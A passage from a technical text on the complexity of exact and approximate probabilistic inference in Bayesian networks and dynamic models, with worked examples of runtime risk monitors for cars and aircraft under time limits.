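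This rule applies directly to the network built from a formula in the previous section. A formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses gives fewer than *n* + 2*m* nodes, and the treewidth is smaller than the number of nodes. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, therefore, no algorithm can answer queries on arbitrary binary networks of treewidth *w* in time 2^(*w*^(1−ε)) multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size. This means the junction tree's factor of 2^(*w*+1) is close to the best possible. For binary networks, this is more than the original theorem provided.

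For variables with many values, the relevant conjecture is FPT ≠ W[1]. It implies that no algorithm can find a clique of *k* nodes, all linked to one another, in a graph of *N* nodes in time *f*(*k*) · *N*^*c*, where the power *c* does not depend on *k*. Checking every set of *k* nodes takes about *N*^*k* time. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, surveys lower bounds that researchers can recover from this conjecture now that the ETH has failed.

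Bodlaender and colleagues had already connected the conjecture to Bayesian networks. Their reduction creates *k* variables, each set at random to one of the graph's *N* nodes, and a true-or-false variable for each pair of them, which is true if the two chosen nodes are linked. A final variable is true if all the pair variables are true, so it has a positive probability exactly when the graph contains a clique of size *k*. So if the conjecture is true, no algorithm for arbitrary networks can run in time *f*(*G*) · |*B*|^*c* with a fixed power *c*. This matters for monitors with few variables that each have many possible values, such as one that tracks ten vehicles with a thousand possible positions each.

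The same paper also examines memory. A program can save memory by recomputing table entries instead of storing them. Enumeration, the extreme case, needs hardly any memory but takes exponential time. Pilipczuk and Wrochna conjectured that certain problems cannot be solved with both limited time and limited memory. If they are right, no deterministic algorithm for exact inference can run in time |*B*|^*g*(*w*) while using only *f*(*w*) · |*B*|^*c* memory, whatever the functions *f* and *g* and the constant *c*. Bodlaender and colleagues prove this conditional result for a close relative of treewidth and argue that it extends to treewidth.

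### Whether some graphs are easier than others

The lower bounds so far come from particular hard networks, and a road-scene network with the same treewidth could be easier because of its shape. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2008) therefore studies the easiest graph of each treewidth. It proves, under two assumptions, that any sequence of graphs with increasing treewidth has tables for which the running time grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth, even with only two values per variable. The theorem concerns undirected models, but a Bayesian network can represent one by adding an observed child for each pair of linked variables.

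The proof uses graph minors, which are graphs obtained from another graph by deleting nodes or links, or by merging two linked nodes into one. Inference on a graph is at least as hard as inference on its minors, because suitable probability tables can reproduce each of these steps. For example, a table that gives probability zero to unequal values forces two variables to be equal, which has the same effect as merging them. Every planar graph, one that can be drawn without crossing links, is a minor of a large enough grid, and that grid is a minor of every graph with large enough treewidth. Since inference on planar graphs is hard, it must be hard on every family of graphs whose treewidth grows without limit.

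The 2008 result relied on two assumptions. The first was that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid minor is at most a fixed power of the grid's side length. Chekuri and Chuzhoy proved this in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (2013), at first with an exponent of 98, and *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem* (2026) lowers the exponent to 6. The remaining assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, is that no polynomial-time method solves all NP problems, even with a different program for each input size. The result does not depend on the ETH.

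A running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth *w* can still grow far more slowly than 2^*w*. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had a sharper bound, which depended on the ETH. Combined with the sixth-power grid theorem, it would have given a minimum running time of roughly 2^(*w*^(1/12)). For a treewidth of 1,000, that exponent is less than 2. So some favourable family of graphs might still allow algorithms much faster than junction trees.

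### Why "tractable only at bounded treewidth" is too strong

Exact inference with a junction tree can take polynomial time even when treewidth grows without limit as the network grows. For example, if a binary network has *n* variables and its treewidth is log₂ *n*, the cost formula gives 2*n*² operations. The common summary of these results, that exact inference is tractable only at bounded treewidth, is therefore false if taken literally, even for junction trees.

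The lower bounds also apply only to algorithms that must accept arbitrary networks, or at least arbitrary tables on a given graph. Kwisthout and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could be fast on networks with special structure, such as particular patterns of arrows or a planar moral graph. Planarity alone does not help, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues' theorem also holds for planar graphs. The clearest exceptions are networks with restricted tables.

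One exception is the Ising model from physics, when its graph is planar and there is no magnetic field. The model represents a magnet as a set of sites that each point up or down, with probabilities that depend on whether neighbouring sites agree. Without a field, no site favours either direction on its own. Physicists can then add up the weights of all the configurations in polynomial time by rewriting the sum in terms of a determinant. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a 1966 paper on this by Michael Fisher. A 100 × 100 grid has treewidth 100, so a junction tree would need tables with about 2¹⁰¹ entries, while the determinant method remains feasible.

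This exception is unlikely to help a traffic monitor. A noisy sensor reading for one cell makes "occupied" more or less likely there, which has the same effect as a magnetic field at that site. The exception therefore does not cover a road map with a reading for every cell.

Tables with many zeros are more useful in engineering. Suppose 21 binary variables represent a car's driving modes, and exactly one mode is active at a time. If all 21 are linked to one another, the treewidth is 20 and the full table has about two million entries, but only 21 are nonzero. A program that stores only those entries needs very little computation. Probabilistic circuits, which a later section describes, can exploit such zeros systematically. But zeros don't guarantee fast inference, since all the tables in the network from Cooper's reduction, except those for the coins, contain only zeros and ones.

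*Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints* (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues, 2014) covers symmetric tables, in which a variable depends only on how many of its parents are true. For example, an alarm that depends on how many of 50 independent sensors fire needs 51 probabilities instead of 2⁵⁰. A program can compute the distribution of the count in about 1,300 steps by adding one sensor at a time. The moral graph still has treewidth 50, because it links the alarm and all 50 sensors to one another. Rosenkrantz and colleagues give an algorithm that works on the graph before moralisation and takes on the order of *n*^(2*k*+3) steps, where *k* is the treewidth of that graph. For the alarm and its sensors, *k* is 1.

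Rosenkrantz and colleagues also state that inference can be #P-hard even when the network is a directed tree, which has treewidth 1, if the tables are not symmetric. The query in this result is the probability of an observation, which is the sum of the probabilities of all complete combinations of values that agree with the observed ones. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such sums, as in the fog example.

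This does not contradict the cost formula, because the treewidth of 1 again refers to the graph before moralisation. Suppose that 50 fair coins are the parents of one node, which is true exactly when the coins satisfy some logical formula. The graph is a star, with treewidth 1, but computing the probability that the central node is true amounts to counting the satisfying assignments, which can be hard even if the logical formula is short. The node's full table would have 2⁵⁰ rows, and the moral graph has treewidth 50. To use the cost formula, an engineer therefore has to measure treewidth on the moral graph, with every table written out in full.

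## Why approximation does not remove the difficulty

A monitor rarely needs an exact probability, so a designer can respond to high treewidth by accepting some error. Whether this helps depends on how the designer measures the error and on whether the query includes evidence. On any network, sampling can quickly give a rough estimate of the probability of a collision on an average drive. But unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee, for every network, a useful estimate of the probability of a collision given the current sensor readings.

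### Absolute and relative error

An estimate of a probability *p* has an absolute error of at most ε if it lies between *p* − ε and *p* + ε. It has a relative error of at most ε if it lies between *p*/(1 + ε) and *p*(1 + ε). If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 0.0001, but it does not meet any bound on relative error. Kwisthout points out in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a guarantee on relative error implies one on absolute error, but not the reverse. Harm is rare, so a monitor usually needs either a small relative error or an absolute error well below its alarm threshold.

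Without evidence, a small absolute error is easy to achieve. Forward sampling draws a random value for each variable, parents first, and repeats this *N* times. The estimate is the fraction of samples in which the event occurs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this fraction is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*N*ε²). For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives

*N* = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

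The formula contains neither the size of the network nor its treewidth. A larger network only makes each sample take proportionally longer. With 100 variables, 18,400 samples take about 2 ms at a billion operations per second.

But each further decimal place of precision multiplies the number of samples by 100. An error of 0.0001 takes 184 million samples, or about 18 seconds on the same network. When the allowed error shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem, even approximation to within an absolute error is hard. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) proves that counting a formula's satisfying assignments to within 2^(*n*/2 − 2) is as hard as counting them exactly. For 50 variables, that tolerance is about 8 million assignments out of 10¹⁵, a probability error of less than one in 100 million.

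No fast method can guarantee a bound on relative error for every network, even without evidence. Such a guarantee would distinguish a probability of zero from a positive one, which is enough to solve satisfiability through Cooper's reduction. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (2021) shows that this holds for any constant factor, so no fast method can guarantee even an estimate within a factor of 1,000. It also holds if no variable has more than two parents.

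Approximation can be intractable even when the probability is known not to be zero. A monotone formula always has a satisfying assignment, so the argument about zero does not apply to it. But Roth proves that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula studied in the same paper, including monotone ones. Fault trees with shared causes are monotone formulas, so an engineer can't assume that a tree with only AND and OR gates will be easy to evaluate, even roughly.

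### What conditioning on evidence changes

In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to approximate conditional probabilities to within any guaranteed absolute error below one half. A constant answer of 0.5 is never off by more than one half, so no fast method can guarantee a smaller error than this on every network.

A small addition to the network built from a formula shows why. Let the formula's variables be *n* fair coins, and let S be the node that is true exactly when the formula is satisfied. Add a separate coin R that is true with probability 1/4ⁿ, and a node E that is true when S or R is true. Suppose the monitor observes that E is true and must compute Pr(S | E).

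- If no assignment satisfies the formula, S is never true. R must have caused E, and Pr(S | E) = 0.
- If some assignment satisfies it, S has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, which is 2ⁿ times that of R. Pr(S | E) is then at least 1/(1 + 1/2ⁿ), which is above 0.999 for ten variables.

An algorithm with a guaranteed error of 0.49 would return at most 0.49 in the first case and more than 0.5 in the second, so it would solve satisfiability.

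The difficulty arises because the evidence is improbable. Before the monitor observes E, forward sampling might estimate the probabilities of S and E as about zero, and both estimates would be correct to within 0.01 for large *n* if few assignments satisfy the formula. The conditional probability is the ratio of these two tiny probabilities, so negligible errors in them can change it from 0 to 1. A warning light with two extremely rare causes, one dangerous and one harmless, poses the same problem, because the risk when the light comes on depends on which cause is rarer.

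This construction has one observed variable. According to Kwisthout, Dagum and Luby's proof also needs only one, and at most three parents per variable. Reducing the number of sensors or parents therefore does not remove the worst case. Randomness does not remove it either. Huggins notes that no randomized polynomial-time program can give a good approximation with high probability unless such programs can solve every problem in NP. *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) notes that threshold questions with evidence are harder to approximate than those without, although both are PP-complete.

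Networks that mix discrete and continuous variables can be hard to approximate even when their graphs are simple. In a polytree, at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the directions of the arrows, and exact inference takes linear time if all the variables are discrete. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that if a polytree also has continuous variables that depend linearly on their parents, with Gaussian noise, guaranteeing an absolute error below one half is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Vehicle models often have this mixture, with discrete faults or manoeuvres that alter a continuous position or speed.

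### The cost of rare events

These theorems concern the worst case, but sampling also becomes slow in ordinary situations when harm is rare. To estimate a probability *p* to within a relative error *r* at 95% confidence takes about

*N* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

samples. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 and an error of 10%, this is about 3.8 million. The estimate needs about 384 harmful outcomes, and each one turns up only once in 10,000 samples.

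This formula relies on the normal approximation. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) uses a theorem that guarantees a bound on the error and requires about 15 million samples here. It also notes that the required number depends on the same probability the program is estimating. A program can use a lower bound on that probability instead, but the best bound it can compute is often so low that it draws exponentially more samples than it needs.

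All 3.8 million samples have to match the sensor readings. Rejection sampling draws complete samples and discards those that contradict the readings. If the readings have a probability of 0.001, the program has to draw about 3.8 billion samples, which takes more than six minutes for a network of 100 variables at the speed assumed above. Sampling is easy to divide among processors, but finishing in 50 ms would take more than 7,000 of them.

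Ordinary evidence can have such a low probability. Ten independent binary sensors, each equally likely to give either reading, produce any particular set of readings on average once in 1,024 samples. With twenty sensors, the rate drops to about once in a million. More sensors give the monitor more information but make rejection sampling slower.

One processor can draw 500,000 samples from this network in 50 ms. About 500 match the evidence, and the expected number of those that also contain the harmful event is 0.05. The program therefore finds no harmful sample about 95% of the time and estimates the risk as zero.

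### Conditions that make approximation tractable

Kwisthout uses fixed-error randomized tractability to examine which restrictions on a network make sampling efficient. The concept applies to randomized programs, like the earlier one for the fog network, that answer correctly with a probability only slightly above one half. A problem is fixed-error tractable for a parameter if, when that parameter is limited, the margin above one half shrinks no faster than polynomially as the network grows.

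The table gives some of the results for absolute error on queries with evidence. A "limited" quantity stays within a fixed bound as the network grows. The bound is a minimum for the allowed error and the probability of the evidence.

| What is limited | Efficient sampling for every such network? |
|---|---|
| Allowed error | No |
| Allowed error, number of parents, number of observed variables | No |
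| Allowed error, probability of the evidence | Yes, by rejection sampling |
| Allowed error, number of observed variables, local variance bound | Yes, by weighted sampling |
| Allowed error, dependence value | Yes, with a Markov chain |

Treewidth does not appear in the table. A network too densely connected for exact inference with a junction tree may still be easy to sample from, provided that its evidence is not too improbable.

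The local variance bound comes from Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all combinations of its parents' values, and the bound is the largest ratio of highest to lowest. In the fog network, the detector fires with probability 0.98 in one case and 0.01 in another, so the bound is 98. Dagum and Luby prove that their algorithm is fast if no conditional probability is extreme. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) cites this as a case where approximate inference is tractable without bounded treewidth. It adds that the running time is polynomial in 1/ε and not in log(1/ε), so each extra digit of precision multiplies the time.

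Huggins points out that small probabilities do not make approximation hard if an event's probability differs by only a small factor between conditions. If brakes fail with probability 0.0001 on dry roads and 0.0003 on wet ones, the ratio is only 3. Approximation becomes hard when relationships are nearly deterministic, because a network can then behave like a logical formula. Good sensors are nearly deterministic. The better a detector distinguishes a pedestrian from an empty road, the larger this ratio is, and for a perfect detector it is infinite.

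The bound only has to hold for the observed and queried variables, so AND and OR gates elsewhere in the network do not invalidate the guarantee on relative error. But if the query is about the accident at the top of a fault tree, the queried variable is itself a gate, and the guarantee does not apply.

The number of observations matters because their ratios multiply. A silent detector has a ratio of 0.99/0.02, or about 50. For ten such detectors the product is nearly 10¹⁷, and the number of samples guaranteed to suffice grows in proportion. If the number of observations is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard again for any error below one half, however close to 1 the individual ratios are, because many weak observations can together be as decisive as one strong one.

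The dependence value multiplies similar ratios over all the unobserved variables instead of taking the largest. Dagum and Chavez's algorithm has a running time proportional to the fourth power of this product. If 100 variables each contribute a ratio of only 1.1, the product is about 13,800 and its fourth power is 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The algorithm is polynomial for networks whose dependence value grows polynomially, but this guarantee doesn't help a monitor that has only 50 ms to respond. The parameter can still help engineers find the parts of a network that slow a sampler down. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) does this with a parameter from such a running-time analysis, and then restructures those parts.

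### Weighted samples and Markov chains under a deadline

Likelihood weighting avoids discarding samples. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws only the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the observations given the drawn values. In the fog example, where the detector is silent and visibility is low, a sample with a pedestrian in fog has weight 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and a sample with a pedestrian in clear air has weight 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The estimated risk is the total weight of the samples with a pedestrian divided by the total weight of all samples.

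As the number of samples grows, the estimate converges to the true probability. But fog and a pedestrian occur together in only 0.5% of samples, and those samples account for 95% of the risk. A monitor that stops after 200 samples has a 37% chance of drawing none of them. It would then typically estimate the risk at about 0.05% instead of 1.13%, and would not raise an alarm set at 1%.

Likelihood weighting needs about 55,000 samples for its estimate to be within 0.13 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time, and so usually on the correct side of the threshold. Rejection sampling needs about 159,000, while the exact calculation takes four products. Dagum and Chavez note that likelihood weighting takes exponential time in general when the evidence is rare. Particle filters, covered in a later section, apply the same weighting to a stream of observations.

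Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods start from a combination of values for all the variables that agrees with the evidence, then repeatedly make small random changes, such as redrawing one variable given the others. These changes are designed so that, in the long run, the chain visits each combination in proportion to its conditional probability, provided it can reach all of them. Every state of the chain matches the evidence, so no samples are discarded for contradicting it, even when the evidence is rare.

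A sampling program may have to run for a very long time before its estimates are accurate. Suppose that, given the evidence, two variables, "the road is icy" and "the tyres have lost grip", agree with probability 0.9999, and that each is true with probability one half. To get from "both true" to "both false", a chain that redraws one variable at a time must pass through a state in which they disagree. Reaching such a state takes about 10,000 updates on average. After 1,000 updates, there is a 90% chance that neither variable has changed, in which case the program reports the probability of ice as 0 or 1, depending on where it started. The output also looks stable, so a simple check for fluctuations would not reveal the error.

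### Loopy belief propagation and variational methods

Loopy belief propagation passes summaries between neighbouring variables, as a junction tree does between bags, but it treats the graph as if it had no loops. Each round takes little computation, and the method is exact on a tree. On a graph with loops, it may never converge, and if it does, the result may be wrong because information can travel around a loop and be counted again as new evidence.

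Loopy belief propagation, an approximate method, can give inaccurate probabilities even with three variables. Suppose each variable is either "danger" or "safe", and every pair is linked by a table that gives agreement nine times the weight of disagreement. If one observation favours "danger" over "safe" for the first variable by two to one, the exact probability of danger for that variable is 67%, but loopy belief propagation converges to 87%. If the observation favours "safe" by two to one instead, the exact probability is 33% and the method gives 13%, so an alarm with a threshold of 20% would not go off.

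Variational methods replace the conditional distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, such as distributions in which all variables are independent. They work best in dense networks where each variable responds to the average of many weak influences, which is where junction trees are slowest. The usual version gives a lower bound on the probability of the evidence that holds even if the program stops early. However, the risk is a ratio of two probabilities, and lower bounds on both do not bound their ratio.

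In the example of ice and grip, the best approximation with independent variables puts nearly all the probability on one of the two likely combinations. It gives the probability of ice as about 0.01% or 99.99%, when the correct value is 50%. More computing time would not help, because no distribution with independent variables represents both combinations well.

Chakraborty and colleagues exclude loopy belief propagation and prematurely stopped MCMC from their comparison because neither bounds its error. They acknowledge that these methods often work well but consider them inappropriate for decisions such as diagnosing a life-threatening disease before a risky treatment. The same objection applies to a monitor that uses one of these methods as its only evidence that a car can safely keep driving.

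### Amortized inference

Amortized inference does most of its computation before deployment. Engineers generate many complete scenes from the model and train a neural network to predict the probability of harm from the observed variables alone. At runtime, the network needs one pass of fixed length, so its running time is predictable, but its estimate has no error bound for the particular evidence observed.

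The hardness results still apply to this approach. A Bayesian network can have variables that encode a logical formula, and the monitor can receive the formula as evidence. If a neural network of polynomial size always had an error below one half, it could decide satisfiability for every formula of a given length. This would contradict the slightly stronger assumption from the previous section, which also rules out using a different program for each input size. It would not contradict P ≠ NP alone, because training can take any amount of time.

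A low average error during testing can also be misleading. Suppose a neural network for the fog example has learned to ignore the visibility sensor. Whenever the detector is silent, the network outputs 0.31%, the correct risk if visibility is unknown. Its average absolute error in these situations is only about 0.3 percentage points, but it never triggers an alarm set at 1%, even in low visibility, when the true risk is 1.13%.

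Rare situations are also rare in the training data. If the evidence occurs in 1 in 1,000 scenes and the risk of harm given that evidence is 1 in 10,000, ten million simulated scenes contain about one example of the evidence and harm together. Engineers can generate more such scenes and correct for their frequency, but they first have to know which situations to generate.

Designers could instead replace the original model with one that answers queries quickly. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) proves that, for any total variation distance below 1/4, it is NP-hard in general to construct a model within that distance of the original that can compute marginal probabilities quickly. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Even a close replacement may give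 wrong answers when the evidence is rare. A replacement within a distance of 0.01 can assign completely different probabilities to the outcomes of situations whose total probability is 0.001, so the conditional risk it computes in those situations could take any value.

### Allowing a gap around the threshold

A monitor may tolerate mistakes when the risk is close to its threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this tolerance makes a problem about as hard as exact counting, deciding with high probability whether a formula has at least *c* satisfying assignments, much easier. The program must still answer "yes" at *c* or more and "no" below *c*/4, but may give either answer in between.

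One method of approximate counting adds random parity constraints, each of which requires an even or odd number of true values among a random set of variables. Each constraint removes about half of the satisfying assignments. To test for a million assignments, the program adds 19 constraints and uses a satisfiability solver to check whether any assignment remains. An average of about two remain if there were originally a million, but the average is below one half if there were fewer than 250,000. The program repeats the test with new constraints and takes the majority result.

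The number of solver calls depends only on the desired confidence, not on the size of the formula. Related methods estimate the count to within a chosen relative error, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that these methods handle formulas with almost a million variables. A program can estimate a conditional risk by separately estimating the two probabilities in the ratio. If each estimate is within 10%, the ratio is within 21%.

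Approximation methods that call a solver bound the error in the estimate but not the running time. Each call requires solving an NP-hard problem, and a solver that usually takes a millisecond may occasionally take minutes. A monitor that depends on one needs a fallback for when the solver misses the deadline.

### What a monitor may report when time runs out

An anytime method has an answer available whenever the program interrupts it, and the answer improves with more time. Dagum and Chavez considered medical emergencies. Their error bounds tighten as samples accumulate, so a system can recommend a treatment at once or wait for a better estimate, depending on how harmful a delay would be. A Markov chain run with a time limit also returns an estimate by the deadline. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, describes using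 a time limit this way in searches for the most probable explanation, where the best explanation found in the available time may not be the most probable one.

For a safety decision, the monitor should report an interval with its estimate. The rejection sampler that found 500 matching samples in 50 ms, none of them harmful, should report a risk below 0.6% with 95% confidence, not a risk of zero. If the risk were higher, 500 samples would all be harmless less than 5% of the time. This bound is 60 times the true risk of 0.01%, but it is low enough to justify continuing if the threshold is 1%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the monitor would need about 3,000 matching samples, all without harm. If no samples match the evidence, the interval is 0 to 100%.

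The 95% confidence applies only if the monitor computes the interval once, at a time that does not depend on the results. If it checks after every batch and stops as soon as the risk appears low enough, it has more than one chance of being wrong. A simple correction for ten planned checks is to allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. The bound after 500 harmless samples is then about 1.1%, which is no longer below the 1% threshold.

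Enumeration can give an interval without any sampling error. The program processes the combinations of unobserved values one at a time, starting with the most probable, and keeps track of the probability it has not yet examined. For a silent detector and low visibility, the bounds narrow as follows:

| Combinations processed | Bounds on the risk |
|---|---|
| Both without a pedestrian | 0 to 23% |
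| Also a pedestrian in clear air | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| Also a pedestrian in fog | exactly 1.13% |

If time runs out after the third combination, a threshold of 1% lies inside the interval, so the model does not justify either decision. A cautious monitor would compare the upper end with the threshold and slow the car down. The last combination has a probability of only 0.005 before the evidence, but it accounts for most of the risk. Processing it earlier would have settled the decision sooner, so a monitor that may have to stop early should examine combinations in order of their possible contribution to harm.

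## Tracking risk over a stream of observations

A vehicle's monitor receives new observations many times a second, and older ones still matter. A single radar echo may be noise, but five in a row probably come from a real obstacle. If the monitor answered each query from scratch, it would have to condition on an ever longer trace of observations. With a suitable model, it can instead summarise the trace in one probability distribution and update it after each observation.

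### Forward filtering on an icy road

A hidden Markov model describes a system that is in one of finitely many states at each time step. The probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor receives an observation that depends on the state but may not identify it.

As an example, van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, describe a car that is on a dry stretch of road, on an icy stretch, or off the road. The sensor recognises dry road but gives the reading "icy" both on ice and off the road. The car starts on dry road and moves between states with these probabilities:

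| Current state | Next: dry | Next: icy | Next: off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Icy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Off-road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every state has a risk, which here is 1 for the off-road state and 0 for the others. In other models, the risk might be the probability of a crash within the next ten steps, which engineers can compute before deployment. The trace risk is the expected risk of the hidden current state, given the trace.

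Three paths can produce the trace dry, icy, icy. The car may have stayed on ice (probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225), slid off after one icy stretch (also 0.225), or left the road immediately (0.1). The last two end off the road, so the trace risk is 0.325 / 0.55 = 13/22, or about 59%.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the trace. Forward filtering avoids listing them by keeping only a belief, the probability of each current state given the trace so far. After each observation, the monitor multiplies the belief by the transition probabilities, removes the states that contradict the observation, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the sensor is noisy, the monitor multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observation in that state instead of removing states.

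| Reading | Dry | Icy | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| icy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| icy | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| icy | 0 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

A dry reading at any point returns the risk to zero, because in this model a car that has left the road never gets back onto it.

An update takes at most one multiplication for each pair of states, however long the trace is. At a billion operations per second, a monitor can handle about 7,000 states in 50 ms even if each can lead to every other, and many more if each has few successors. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) points out that exact fractions need more digits as the trace gets longer. A monitor can keep the number of digits fixed by rounding every probability up, which adds a growing error but never underestimates the risk.

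### Why variables become correlated

Filtering scales well with the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty binary variables have 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and storing one belief over them takes 8.6 GB.

A dynamic Bayesian network describes such a system compactly. It has a copy of every variable for each time step, with arrows from one step to the next and the same probability tables at every step. *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs* (Murphy and Weiss, 2013) uses a model of freeway traffic. Each location is either free-flowing or congested, depending on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours, and has a sensor that gives a noisy measurement of speed. The transition table for each location has eight rows, so 30 locations need about 240 numbers.

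The belief doesn't stay compact, however. Suppose the locations start out independent. After one step, locations 1 and 3 are correlated because both depend on the earlier state of location 2. If location 1 is congested now, location 2 probably was one step earlier, so location 3 probably is now too. After two steps, locations up to four apart share an influence, and after 15 steps all 30 do. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) gives a sparsely connected example in which every variable is correlated with every other by the third time step, or by the second with an observation.

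A network that covers many time steps can have a treewidth close to the number of variables in one step, even if each variable has few parents. Murphy and Weiss describe an exact method that processes the freeway one location at a time. For 30 locations, it reduces an update from 2⁶⁰ operations to about 30 × 2³². At a billion operations per second, the update would take about two minutes instead of 36 years, which is still far too slow for a monitor.

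### Boyen and Koller's projection

Boyen and Koller's method removes most correlations after every update. It divides the variables into groups and stores a separate distribution for each, as if the groups were independent. When an observation arrives, the program performs one exact update, which creates correlations between the groups. It then computes each group's new distribution and discards those correlations. With one freeway location per group, the belief consists of 30 numbers, and an update takes on the order of 500 operations.

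Small errors could accumulate over thousands of updates. Boyen and Koller prove that the expected error stays bounded if the system is random enough to shrink old errors. They measure this randomness by the mixing rate γ. For each pair of current states, they take the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching each next state and add these up. The mixing rate is the lowest such sum for any pair. In the icy-road model, off-road is the only next state that dry and off-road share. Its probability is 0.1 from dry and 1 from off-road, so the sum for this pair is 0.1. No other pair has a lower sum, so γ = 0.1.

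Each time step multiplies the old error by at most 1 − γ. If each projection adds an error of at most ε, the total expected error is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ,

or ten times ε in the icy-road model. The error here is relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A relative entropy of 0.02 still allows the probability of an event to be wrong by up to 0.1, so a monitor with a threshold of 1% needs a much smaller value.

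The guarantee is weaker for systems with many interacting parts. If each part has a mixing rate of at least γ, depends on at most *r* parts and influences at most *q*, the rate for the whole system is at least (γ/*r*)^*q*. On the freeway, *r* and *q* are both 3, counting the location itself, so with γ = 0.2 the bound allows a total error 3,375 times that of a single projection. But in Boyen and Koller's experiments on models of freeway traffic and a water purification plant, projection lost little accuracy and was orders of magnitude faster than exact filtering.

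The theorem covers the average error over all the observation sequences the system might produce. Boyen and Koller warn that the error after a very unlikely sequence may be large, although it then shrinks again. This matters for a safety monitor because dangerous situations often begin with unusual observations.

Projection can also discard the correlation that determines the risk. Suppose two cars are either both in the left lane or both in the right lane, with probability 1/2 each. If each car forms its own group, the estimated probability that they share a lane drops from 100% to 50%. Boyen and Koller recommend keeping strongly correlated variables in the same group, which slows updates.

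Even one exact update may take too long. On a 20 × 20 grid of road cells, where each cell depends on its neighbours' previous states, it takes about 400 × 2²⁰ operations, or 0.4 seconds. Murphy and Weiss's factored frontier algorithm avoids building a joint distribution over the groups, and needs about 26,000 operations if each cell has five parents. The algorithm is equivalent to one pass of loopy belief propagation, and it treats a cell's parents as independent even though they are not. In Murphy and Weiss's tests, a few more passes gave more accurate results than Boyen and Koller's method, although the estimates on the freeway model oscillated until Murphy and Weiss damped the updates. Those tests estimated past states from complete recordings, so they used later observations that a live monitor would not have.

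### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief as a set of samples, called particles, each of which is a complete state. After each observation, the program moves each particle to a random next state, weights it by the probability of the observation in that state, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. With 1,000 particles on the icy road, about 900 are on ice and 100 off the road after the first icy reading. At the next step, about 450 move to dry road, and the second icy reading eliminates them. Of the 550 that remain, about 325 are off the road, which gives the correct risk of 59%.

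A particle filter's running time depends on the number of particles and variables. Correlations need no special treatment because each particle holds a value for every variable. But particle filters tend to perform poorly when the state has many variables, as *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2011) notes. *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues, 2013) explains that the usual particle filter moves particles without using the latest observation. Many particles land in states that make the observation improbable, and the computation spent on them is wasted.

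Rare hazards cause a more serious problem. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a car's brakes were damaged before the journey. With 1,000 particles, there is a 90% chance that none has damaged brakes. If none does, and the model doesn't allow damage to arise later, the basic filter will report a zero probability of damage for the whole journey, however badly the car brakes.

Doucet and colleagues reduce such problems by sampling only some of the variables and computing the distribution of the others exactly for each particle. In the brake example, each particle could carry an exact probability of damage, which starts at 0.0001 and rises as braking gets worse. Doucet and colleagues prove that the weights then vary no more than if the program sampled every variable, so it needs fewer particles for the same precision. But each particle takes more computation, and the method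 requires a group of variables whose distribution is easy to compute exactly once the others are known. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) describes another combination, factored particle filtering, which keeps a separate set of samples for each group of variables. It is meant to need fewer samples than an ordinary particle filter and to allow larger groups than Boyen and Koller's method.

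### When some choices have no probabilities

Engineers may have too little data to assign a probability to every event. Junges and colleagues consider a landing aircraft like the one in the first section, with a maintenance vehicle waiting near the runway. Engineers know the perception system's error rates but not how likely the vehicle is to start crossing, so they model its movements as nondeterministic, listing the possible choices without giving them probabilities. A model that combines such choices with probabilities is a Markov decision process. Its trace risk is the highest risk, given the trace, that any way of making the choices could produce.

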